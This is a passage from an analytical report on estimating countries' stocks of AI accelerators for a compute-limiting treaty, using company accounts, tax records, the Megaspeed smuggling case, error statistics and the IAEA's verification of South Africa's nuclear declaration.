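
All three companies have shares listed in Hong Kong. They publish audited figures for capital spending and computer equipment but not the number of accelerators, so an examiner would have to start from the growth in the equipment line, as with Meta.

The next step, dividing by a cost per chip, is much less reliable in China because the cost depends on how the company got its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. These H20s had the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, so each H100-equivalent cost roughly $82,000. A Blackwell that costs $50,000 to install and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents costs $20,000 per H100-equivalent. Resale prices on the Chinese gray market can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged.

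| How a company might spend $10 billion | Cost per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20s from Nvidia | $82,000 | 122,000 |
| Blackwells on the gray market, at twice the usual cost | $40,000 | 250,000 |
| Blackwells at the usual cost | $20,000 | 500,000 |

The same rise in the equipment line could represent four times as much computing power at one company as at another. Huawei chips would have yet another price, which is not in the accounts.

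Alibaba may have obtained accelerators in more than one of these ways. In Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), people familiar with the matter said Alibaba was one of several suspected end customers for smuggled Super Micro servers. Alibaba rents Nvidia chips from Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). US rules allow such rentals outside China. Any smuggled servers Alibaba owned would be in its equipment line alongside legal ones. The rented chips belong in the declaration of the country where they are located.

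Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China. A Chinese company therefore has little reason under domestic law to keep smuggled accelerators off its asset register, even if it would not want American officials to see that register. An inspector with access to it might find chips that Nvidia's sales records list under another country.

#### The state telecom operators

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-controlled, but they also have listed shares. They tell investors how much computing capacity they have for AI, in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, so the conversion is simple if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers:

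1 EFLOPS = 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1,011 H100-equivalents

An operator that reported 30 EFLOPS would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents if the figure was for 16-bit operations. Estimating chip stock from reported computing power avoids the uncertainty over prices, and the result is more useful than a chip count for a treaty that sets its limits in computing power. But the examiner would have to check which operations the operator counted, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and an 8-bit figure would mean only about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The examiner would also have to check whether the total includes partners' capacity, since a local data center might report the same machines.

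Tenders can show what the operators meant to buy. A tender for 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each gives a count of 8,000 accelerators without any assumption about cost. The examiner would still need delivery records, because an operator can cancel an order or receive fewer servers than it asked for.

#### Approvals and tenders in Xinjiang

Plans can far exceed the eventual stock. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* recounts that Bloomberg reporters reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for data centers in western China with nearly 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. About 80,500 of them were for a single state-owned data center in Xinjiang, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Another company, Nyocor, planned 625 servers with 5,000 H100s in total, starting with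 250.

American officials doubted that China could obtain so many banned chips. The documents are still useful because they give an examiner addresses, project owners and server counts. If China declared no accelerators at the Xinjiang site, inspectors could ask for the tender results and visit. Adding all 115,000 chips to an estimate of China's stock would be a mistake, because permission to build doesn't prove that the chips were delivered.

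#### Companies that rent out computing power

Sharetronic is a listed Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers. The evidence about its servers came from tax invoices rather than its accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes records from China's State Taxation Administration of the sale of 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. If each server held eight accelerators, the sale involved about 2,460 accelerators at $37,000 each.

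The group's consolidated accounts would not show this transaction, because consolidation removes sales between a parent and its subsidiary. The servers would still be counted there, under equipment if the group kept them to rent out or under inventory if it meant to resell them. An examiner who checked only the equipment line could therefore miss servers held for resale.

The tax authority probably has the most complete Chinese records, because it holds invoices from private and listed companies alike, with the quantity and often the model of what they bought. To prepare an accurate declaration, the Chinese government could search those invoices and its central bank's register of claims on movable property. A foreign examiner would need the government's permission to do the same.

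#### ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may well be one of China's largest users of accelerators, but it has no listed shares and publishes no accounts, so the method used for Meta cannot be applied to it. An examiner has to rely on other companies' records. Epoch AI gives ByteDance as an example of a customer that rents AI computing from Oracle, and those machines are in Oracle's accounts. For accelerators that ByteDance owns, an examiner could check the records of its suppliers and data center landlords. These records cannot show that a list of ByteDance's accelerators is complete, because the company may have suppliers that the examiner does not know about.

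#### Universities and research institutes

Public institutions in China publish records of some of their purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

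The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts worth millions of dollars, so a search of contract titles or amounts could easily miss them. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. All 56 chips would fit in seven servers, which makes this method better suited to finding small clusters than to estimating a national total.

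### The United States government

National laboratories in the United States publish the size of their main supercomputers. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists 7,168 Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100) in Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and 2,240 in Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory. The index treats chip counts for national supercomputers as exact, while its figures for large companies and government-backed projects are estimates or announced commitments.

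The two machines together have 9,408 A100s, or about 3,000 H100-equivalents. Anyone could notice if the government left either out of its declaration. Information about hardware used for secret work is sometimes public too. For example, the Energy Department has published the specifications of El Capitan, a supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for nuclear weapons research.

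Intelligence agencies and the military do not publish anything similar for their classified systems. Some of the accelerators they use may still be in company accounts, because Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud data centers for classified government work. The companies' published totals would include the cost of those accelerators, but the companies could not let inspectors in to check them against the asset registers without the government's consent.

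A government may also not know exactly what it owns. The US Defense Department has had a full financial audit every year since fiscal 2018. In at least the first seven, its auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning they could not get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were right. Property held by contractors has been a recurring problem. A server that the department owns and a contractor runs could be missing from both registers if each assumes the other has recorded it.

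A disclaimer does not mean the property is missing. The Marine Corps, which is part of the department, received a clean opinion for fiscal 2023, so a military service can keep records that pass an audit. Accelerators should also be easier to count than ammunition or spare parts, because there are fewer of them and each costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Poor records would still make a treaty harder to enforce. If the department declared 50,000 accelerators and inspectors found 51,000, the government could plausibly blame bookkeeping errors whether or not it had hidden the other 1,000. The parties could reduce this problem by having each military physically count its accelerators before the first declaration instead of copying the number from its accounts.

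### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was a little-known company when it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It had to file accounts in Singapore. Several governments and Nvidia have inspected it, and reporters have obtained customs records of its imports, but the number of accelerators it holds is still in dispute.

#### The company and its filings

Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of the company's filings, reports that Megaspeed was registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International. It shared that name with a Chinese gaming company and was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023. According to Thairath Online, the gaming group had sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, Megaspeed passed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, and four days later it officially became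 an Nvidia cloud partner.

The Singapore filings give these figures.

| Megaspeed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $33 million | $3 billion |
| Revenue | None | $294 million |
| Loss after tax | $21,283 | $20 million |
| Cash spent on investing | – | $844,555 |

Estimating Megaspeed's capital expenditure from the cash it spent on investing would suggest that it bought 19 accelerators in 2024, at $45,000 each. At the same price, it would have had about 67,000 if all $3 billion of its assets were AI equipment.

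Such a large gap can arise without false accounts. A cash-flow statement leaves out equipment acquired on credit or under a lease, and customers may have paid in advance. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and has not explained how it funded its purchases. An examiner should ask for the notes on debts and unpaid bills whenever assets grow much faster than investment spending.

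The $3 billion cannot be treated as equipment either. According to customs data, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 to November 2025. But Cryptopolitan reported that it completed most of its purchases of Nvidia processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. If those purchases made up most of the value of its imports, it had imported less than about $2.3 billion by the end of 2024. The remaining $700 million or more of the $3 billion could be deposits on later orders, money owed by customers or something else.

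Revenue gives a rough lower estimate of the fleet's size. At the rents and usage that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave, about 21,000 Hoppers would earn $294 million in a year. If the fleet grew evenly from nothing over the year, it would have reached about 42,000 by December. Even a correct December estimate would have been out of date by mid-May because of the purchases made before then.

The filings also did not reliably show who ran the company. They list Tan and a company secretary as the only officers, and media reports said that Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023. But US agencies say she was chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*. Singapore's government called her one of the company's key controllers. Police there warned her for knowingly giving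 inaccurate information that played down her role, though they found insufficient evidence of offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases.

#### The missing 50,000

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, would be worth about $1.7 billion and provide about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

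Megaspeed denied any wrongdoing and said it complied with US export controls. Nvidia said it had inspected the data centers several times, that all the chips were accounted for on site, and that it had found no evidence of diversion. It also said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS later examined the ownership records and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China illegally.

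The difference could have an innocent explanation. Some GPUs may have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia had not yet visited. Customs entries might also count the same hardware twice, for example if it left for repair and came back. But if all 136,000 GPUs were present, Megaspeed should be able to produce them, and a check would be quick. If 37 per cent were missing and inspectors picked ten serial numbers at random from the suppliers' shipping lists, they would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one GPU that Megaspeed could not show them. They would need lists from more than one company, because World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting, describes about $2 billion of purchases, mostly through an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur.

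Megaspeed rents its data-center space, so as a second check, an examiner could get its leases from its landlords and add up the power they provide. At the power per chip that Epoch AI estimates for CoreWeave's Hoppers and early Blackwells, 136,000 GPUs would need about 200 to 283 MW, and 86,000 would need 127 to 179 MW. If the leases totaled 150 MW, the company could not have been running all the GPUs it imported.

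Other companies have already disclosed some of this information. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 MW in Malaysia, once earmarked for Megaspeed, to another customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. That is enough for 33,000 to 46,000 GPUs. Crescendo, a listed Malaysian developer, also disclosed that a Megaspeed subsidiary had bought 52.54 acres of land from it and paid late. Both companies had to inform investors or lenders about a customer that published little itself, though neither disclosure shows where the GPUs are.

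#### Inspections and investigations

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The Malaysian ministry later disputed this account of its role, saying that its visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared the company (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

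Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips. It has required one to export or re-export high-performance American chips only since July 2025, after Megaspeed's main buying period. Any chips exported before then would have no permit application on record, and the ministry is now reviewing customs records with Malaysian customs officials. Singapore is examining whether servers that passed through it on their way to Malaysia went somewhere else.

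The American investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents made an on-site check with Singaporean officials. Neither government has published a count from that visit.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, so they now need approval to receive American exports and will probably not get it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) repeated Megaspeed's statement that it runs a lawful business. In the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*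 (2026) points out. No charges against the company were public as of 9 November, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*.

An examiner can also use the list to identify companies to audit. An audit of only Megaspeed International in Singapore could miss servers on the books of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian company that imports them.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make a complete inventory of its GPUs. The inventory could settle the matter if the firm starts from the suppliers' shipping records, rather than Megaspeed's own register, and publishes its method.

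Speedmatrix's servers may also need to be counted soon. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data-center company DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix in December because of the blacklisting. If a lease ends, Speedmatrix has to move any servers it keeps in the landlord's building, and each move makes them harder to match to an earlier count.

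### How many smuggled chips the records may miss

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a median of 660,000. Its median estimate for Nvidia chips that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000. If both medians are right, official sales figures leave out about 60 per cent of the Nvidia computing power in China.

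Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. The first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the amount each sells and adds chips that bypass those sellers, which gives a median of 700,000.

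In the first estimate, the Super Micro prosecution accounts for 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted, in which case the alleged total would fall to about 171,000.

The estimate depends even more on the detection rate. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators detect 25 per cent of smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total is 600,000. It is 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and under 190,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the rate for chip smuggling may be quite different.

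The final range is also probably too narrow. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledges shrinks the range. That would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated, but both estimates rely on press investigations and include some of the same cases.

Earlier estimates were lower but overlapped with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers could exaggerate, and several could advertise the same servers.

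Customs records provide newer evidence that does not depend on sellers or informants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for 64,000 to 80,000 accelerators at $40,000 to $50,000 each. Some of the difference may arise because importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A Malaysian server sent through Hong Kong could then be counted in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

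Suppliers can also ask whether their customers still have the servers. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check this with buyers in Southeast Asia. Without such checks, a smuggled accelerator can appear differently in three companies' records. Nvidia records it as sold to the first buyer, that buyer may keep it on its register to hide the resale, and the Chinese company that now runs it may list it as ordinary computer equipment. The accelerator would be counted twice if both companies' governments declared what was on the registers, and not at all if the first buyer wrote it off as scrap and the Chinese company left it off its register.

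## Adding up a national total and testing a declaration against it

To get a national total from company chip counts, an examiner has to divide each company's count between countries, because published accounts cover a whole group, including its subsidiaries abroad. Some accelerators also appear in more than one company's records, and the examiner has to count these only once.

### Owner, location and user

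An accelerator can belong to a company in one country, sit in a second and do work for customers in a third. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in Malaysia to the Chinese company Alibaba. If 10,000 of these chips were counted by owner, they would add to Singapore's total; by location, to Malaysia's; and by user, to China's.

A treaty should probably count chips by location, because inspectors can visit a building and the local government can enforce the rules there. Most public data does not count them that way. In its ownership database, Epoch AI assigns chips to the companies that control them and does not cover location. It notes that the large American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a separate database of the computing power that five leading AI developers use, much of which they rent.

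For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 large AI systems, including their locations. They found about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. They estimate that their data covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025, but believe the distribution is broadly representative.

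Uneven coverage could change these shares a lot. If Pilz and colleagues found 20 per cent of American capacity but only 10 per cent of capacity elsewhere, the true shares would be 60 per cent for the United States and 24 per cent for China.

Companies also end their financial years on different dates. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, while Meta, Alphabet and Amazon use December. Suppose a company had 400,000 accelerators at the end of one June and 700,000 a year later. If it added the same number every month, it had about 550,000 on 31 December, so the earlier accounts would be about 150,000 too low for a declaration with that date. If its fleet instead grew by the same percentage every month, the December total was about 529,000.

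Some accelerators will not have reached their final owner by the declaration date. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's own inventory, which was valued at $21 billion at the end of 2025. It also counts chips as the final customer's when Nvidia delivers them to a server maker, which may be in a different country from the customer. An examiner can't estimate the number of accelerators in Nvidia's inventory by dividing the $21 billion by the installed cost of one, because companies generally value inventory at what it cost them, and the total may include unfinished parts.

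### Records that show the country

American and international accounting rules require listed companies to report some long-lived assets by location, but usually only for the home country and any others large enough to matter. Microsoft reports that 63 per cent of its long-lived assets are in the United States. If it had two million accelerators and they were distributed the same way, 1.26 million would be in the United States. But servers may be more concentrated in one country than offices and goodwill are. If 75 per cent of the accelerators were actually in the United States, the estimate would be 240,000 too low.

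Local subsidiaries' accounts can improve on group-wide figures. In the United Kingdom, for example, a foreign cloud company's subsidiary normally has to publish its own accounts even when the parent has published figures for the group. An examiner should check what the subsidiary owns, because one company in the group may run the building while another owns the servers.

Large multinational groups also file confidential country-by-country reports with tax authorities, under rules that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development designed. These reports give the net book value of a group's tangible assets in each country. An examiner would need to add back depreciation and separate servers from buildings, but would at least know which countries to ask about.

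Local property tax returns may come closest to what an examiner needs. Loudoun County in Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, and it taxes the computer equipment inside them as well as the buildings. Virginia businesses report the equipment they had in a county on 1 January, with its original cost and year of purchase. These returns would give an examiner the gross cost of equipment at a known location, one day after most companies' year-end.

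The owner of the equipment generally reports it, even when it is in a rented hall. The returns can therefore reveal a private tenant that publishes no accounts and whose servers do not appear in the landlord's books.

Without the returns, the examiner could work backwards from the tax:

original cost = tax paid ÷ tax rate ÷ share of original cost that is taxable

Suppose a county levies a 4 per cent annual tax on half the original cost of new equipment. A company that pays $36 million has $1.8 billion of new equipment, enough for 40,000 accelerators at $45,000 each. If the equipment is a year older and the taxable share has fallen to 40 per cent, the same payment implies $2.25 billion of equipment and 50,000 accelerators. These rates are invented, but an examiner using a real county's tax schedule would also need to know the equipment's age.

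Virginia keeps each company's property tax return confidential, so the public sees only totals that mix accelerators with ordinary servers and network equipment. Some states, including Ohio and New York, do not tax most business equipment. A treaty would have to give examiners access to the returns where they exist and to another source of records elsewhere.

Companies have a reason to report too little equipment to a tax office and too much to a lender. If a company's tax return and its lender's equipment list both show 40,000 accelerators, the examiner can therefore trust that number more than if it appeared in only one of them.

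### Counting each accelerator once

Suppose a leasing company buys 10,000 accelerators with a bank loan and leases them to a cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. All four organisations now have a record of the same machines, so adding up the records would give 40,000 accelerators.

| Organisation | Record | Adds to the national total | Use to the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that runs the machines | List of equipment at the site | 10,000 | Main entry |
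| Leasing company | Asset register and lease | 0 | Confirms owner and location |
| Bank | List of collateral | 0 | Confirms serial numbers |
| AI developer | Contract for computing power | 0 | Shows who uses the machines |

The simplest rule is that each site's operator lists every accelerator there, including those that belong to customers, and only operators' lists count toward the total. Owners and lenders would still report the chips so that examiners could compare the lists. A serial number that is on a lender's list but not on any site's list may indicate an omission.

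The rule is harder to apply when the examiner has only financial totals. Under international accounting standards, a company that leases servers from their owner for several years usually records the value of its right to use them, called a right-of-use asset. The owner may still record the servers too. If the servers cost $450 million and the right to use them is worth $300 million, adding the two gives $750 million, or almost 17,000 accelerators at $45,000 each, instead of 10,000. The examiner should leave out right-of-use assets whenever the owner's equipment is already in the total.

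Joint ventures can instead cause an undercount, because a company that owns a minority share of a data center may report only the value of its investment, with no servers in its property note. Outside investors already own part of one of xAI's sites, and Epoch AI expects the same at Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building. The examiner should count every accelerator at such a site once, however ownership is divided.

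Governments could also exchange lists of the accelerators their companies hold abroad. If Singapore reported that its companies held 80,000 accelerators in Malaysia, but Malaysia's declaration included only 60,000 with Singaporean owners, the two governments would have to explain the other 20,000. These lists would not add to either country's total.

### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

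Koopmanschap and Barten give the best summary of the progress outside researchers have made. Of an estimated 20.2 million accelerators worldwide, Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to named companies. It attributes another 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and the remaining 3.36 million to others, including smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million accelerators unaccounted for. This is a judgment, since nobody has yet traced those chips.

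Even the 15.7 million figure comes mostly from Epoch AI's model, which uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's revenue among its customers. Bloomberg's analysts put Amazon at 7.5 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue and Alphabet at 5.6 per cent in early 2025. Epoch AI derives 7.4 per cent for Amazon and 6.3 per cent for Alphabet from Omdia's estimates of chip purchases.

For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted its estimates of the largest buyers' shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue to match Nvidia's statements about those customers as a group. It raised Amazon and Google to about 9 per cent each and assumed 7 to 8 per cent for Oracle, for which it had less evidence.

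Epoch AI attributes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them. This method will work less well once Anthropic receives the TPUs it has ordered.

Coverage is much lower than 78 per cent for a national total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centers had identified sites containing only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million accelerators. Epoch AI's "China" category covers official sales to companies based in mainland China. It is not a national total either, because it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that those companies rent abroad.

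Declarations can also be checked against world sales. If every country declared its stock and the total came to 18 million chips when 20.2 million should exist, about 2.2 million would be missing. The comparison would not show which government had left them out. The 20.2 million is also uncertain because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* acknowledges, chip companies do not consistently disclose their exact sales. A 5 per cent error in that figure would be about a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

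### An invented declaration of 900,000

Suppose a country declares 900,000 H100-equivalents. An examiner removes the duplicates and divides the holders into three groups. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in each estimate.

| Evidence | Estimate, H100-equivalents | Standard error | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected asset registers | 600,000 | 1% | 6,000 |
| Published accounts with good detail | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
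| Private holders, from partial records | 150,000 | 25% | 37,500 |
| Total | 950,000 | | About 39,000 |

If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the examiner combines them by adding their squares:

combined error = √(6,000² + 10,000² + 37,500²) ≈ 39,000

The estimate is 50,000 above the declaration, or about 1.3 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest country would have an excess at least this large about one time in ten. An examiner checking 20 honest countries with records this good should expect about two such excesses.

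The result is still weak evidence. It is about 2.2 times as likely if the country has hidden exactly 50,000 H100-equivalents as if it has hidden none. If the examiner previously gave an omission that size a 10 per cent chance and an honest declaration a 90 per cent chance, the chance of an omission is now about 20 per cent. That could justify more questions but not an accusation.

The examiner should direct those questions at the private holders, which account for only 16 per cent of the estimated stock but nearly all of the uncertainty. Reducing their error from 25 to 10 per cent would lower the combined error to 19,000, and an excess of 50,000 would then be 2.6 standard errors. Eliminating every error in the inspected registers would barely change the combined error.

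#### When the errors are related

The calculation is too optimistic if the examiner used the same price per chip for two groups. If that price is too low, both counts will be too high, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. In general, for two groups *a* and *b*:

combined error² = error *a*² + error *b*² + 2 × *r* × error *a* × error *b*

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If all the uncertainty in the second and third groups comes from the same price, their joint error is 10,000 + 37,500 = 47,500. Including the first group raises the error to about 48,000, so the excess of 50,000 is now only just over one standard error.

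A wrong price could explain the entire excess. Suppose the examiner estimated the 350,000 H100-equivalents in those two groups by dividing $15.75 billion of spending by $45,000. If each one cost $52,500, the same spending bought only 300,000, and the total falls to the 900,000 the country declared. The examiner should therefore recalculate the total with several plausible prices before treating any excess as suspicious.

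Epoch AI warns that the errors in its company estimates are related. Each estimate's uncertainty includes uncertainty about Nvidia's total chip sales, so if that total is too high, the estimates for many companies will be too high together. Mistakes in dividing the total between the largest buyers can partly cancel out, because too many chips for one buyer usually means too few for another. They may not cancel out in a national total if the two buyers keep their chips in different countries.

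#### The smallest stock that the records could reveal

Suppose the examiner wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest country and at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a dishonest one. The test would catch a dishonest country that reliably only if it hid at least 129,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.3 standard errors. Nuclear inspectors use the same multiple to work out how much missing material their measurements could detect.

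Much smaller stocks could break an agreement. Besides the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds for regulation equivalent to about 100 H100s in one proposal and 1,000 in another. The proposals they compare also set different limits on how many operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Prohibited above | Proposal | Time to reach the limit with 50,000 H100-equivalents |
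|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | 14 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 19 months |

These times apply if the hidden accelerators are connected in one cluster and run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Under the strictest limit, the 50,000 accelerators that could be mistaken for an error in the records would be enough to break the agreement within a day.

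To detect 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents with the same reliability, the examiner would need a combined error of about 3,000, or 0.3 per cent of the total, but the inspected registers alone have an error of 6,000 in this example.

### Material unaccounted for: the nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have a standard measure for the difference between what a facility's records imply and what is there. They call it material unaccounted for, or MUF:

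MUF = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The same formula works for accelerators. Suppose a country starts with 900,000, receives 300,000, and exports or destroys 50,000. It should have 1,150,000. If inspectors count 1,146,000, 4,000 are unaccounted for.

Some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal in a uranium plant, because measurements are imprecise and material remains inside pipes. Accelerators are easier to account for, since each is a separate object, usually with a serial number. If the opening stock came from a list of machines, inspectors can ask what happened to each of the 4,000 missing accelerators. If it was estimated by dividing spending by price, the gap of 4,000 may just be an error in that estimate.

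#### South Africa's first declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check South Africa's first declaration of nuclear material against old operating and accounting records. The country's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, ten days after South Africa finished recovering the highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons programme, which had built six bombs and started a seventh. South Africa declared its nuclear material in October but did not mention the weapons.

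The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the first check. South Africa initially offered only the operating records of the pilot plant where it had made highly enriched uranium, and the inspectors said this was not enough. They also obtained accounting records, electricity use data, uranium import records, and the operating records of a second, larger enrichment plant.

Many of these records went back to the mid-1970s. Safeguards agreements required operators to keep them for only five years, so the inspectors were lucky that the older ones still existed. An AI treaty could require companies to keep all purchase, disposal and location records from the day of signature, before a government decides to discard any.

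The inspectors used the records to calculate how much uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion, had entered and left each plant. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 in the product and leaves less in the waste, known as depleted uranium. The total should stay the same, but the amounts entering and leaving did not match at either plant.

Part of the explanation may have been financial. Managers at the pilot plant had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, because they considered it nearly worthless. South Africa also supplied yearly MUF figures that it had calculated for financial control, but IAEA inspectors considered them too uncertain to use. The managers had been unwilling to stop production to take better measurements.

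A company might be similarly careless with fully depreciated accelerators, so an examiner should expect the worst records for the oldest machines.

The 1992 check found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, despite the discrepancies. In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons. The inspectors had already visited one of the programme's sites, at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had prepared two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s. Their hosts had told them that a building there was an air force store and workshop.

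#### How the inspectors resolved the discrepancy

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that inspectors made four more visits and reviewed many thousands of the pilot plant's records. They examined particular periods of operation and shutdown and obtained technical reports on chemical losses that had reduced the plant's output. The discrepancy shrank until normal uncertainty in the records could explain it.

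They then estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced and found that the estimate was consistent with the declared amount. They also compared the weapons programme's records with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the uranium, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back.

An examiner could do the same for accelerators by comparing a company's purchases with the power at its sites, as with Megaspeed's leases.

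Accounts of the South African case differ on whether the original declaration left out some uranium. Olli Heinonen, in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, suggests that the figures agreed after inspectors added previously unreported uranium from the weapons programme. The IAEA inspectors found the plant's capacity consistent with the amount originally declared. Their account deserves more weight because it is earlier and first-hand. If they were right, South Africa had declared all its uranium but concealed what it was for.

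The IAEA gave the second plant lower priority because it produced uranium unsuitable for weapons, and the discrepancy there was still unexplained in September 1993. According to Heinonen, the agency's annual statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. By then South Africa had also accepted stronger inspection rules.

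This precedent supports using old records, but the conditions were favourable. South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons, and it let the inspectors go wherever they asked. Inspectors under an AI treaty might face a government that is still hiding chips and wants them to fail.

### Books falsified on government orders

A government that controls companies, banks, auditors and the tax office could order all of them to produce false records that agree with one another. It could also order them to destroy the real ones. On 17 March 1993, South Africa's president ordered officials to destroy the nuclear weapons programme's documents. They finished six days later, the day before he announced that the programme had existed.

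Foreign auditors are only a partial safeguard. Chinese companies' auditors are often local firms, even when they belong to international networks, and American regulators could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022. A government willing to break a treaty could also keep an auditor's files from inspectors.

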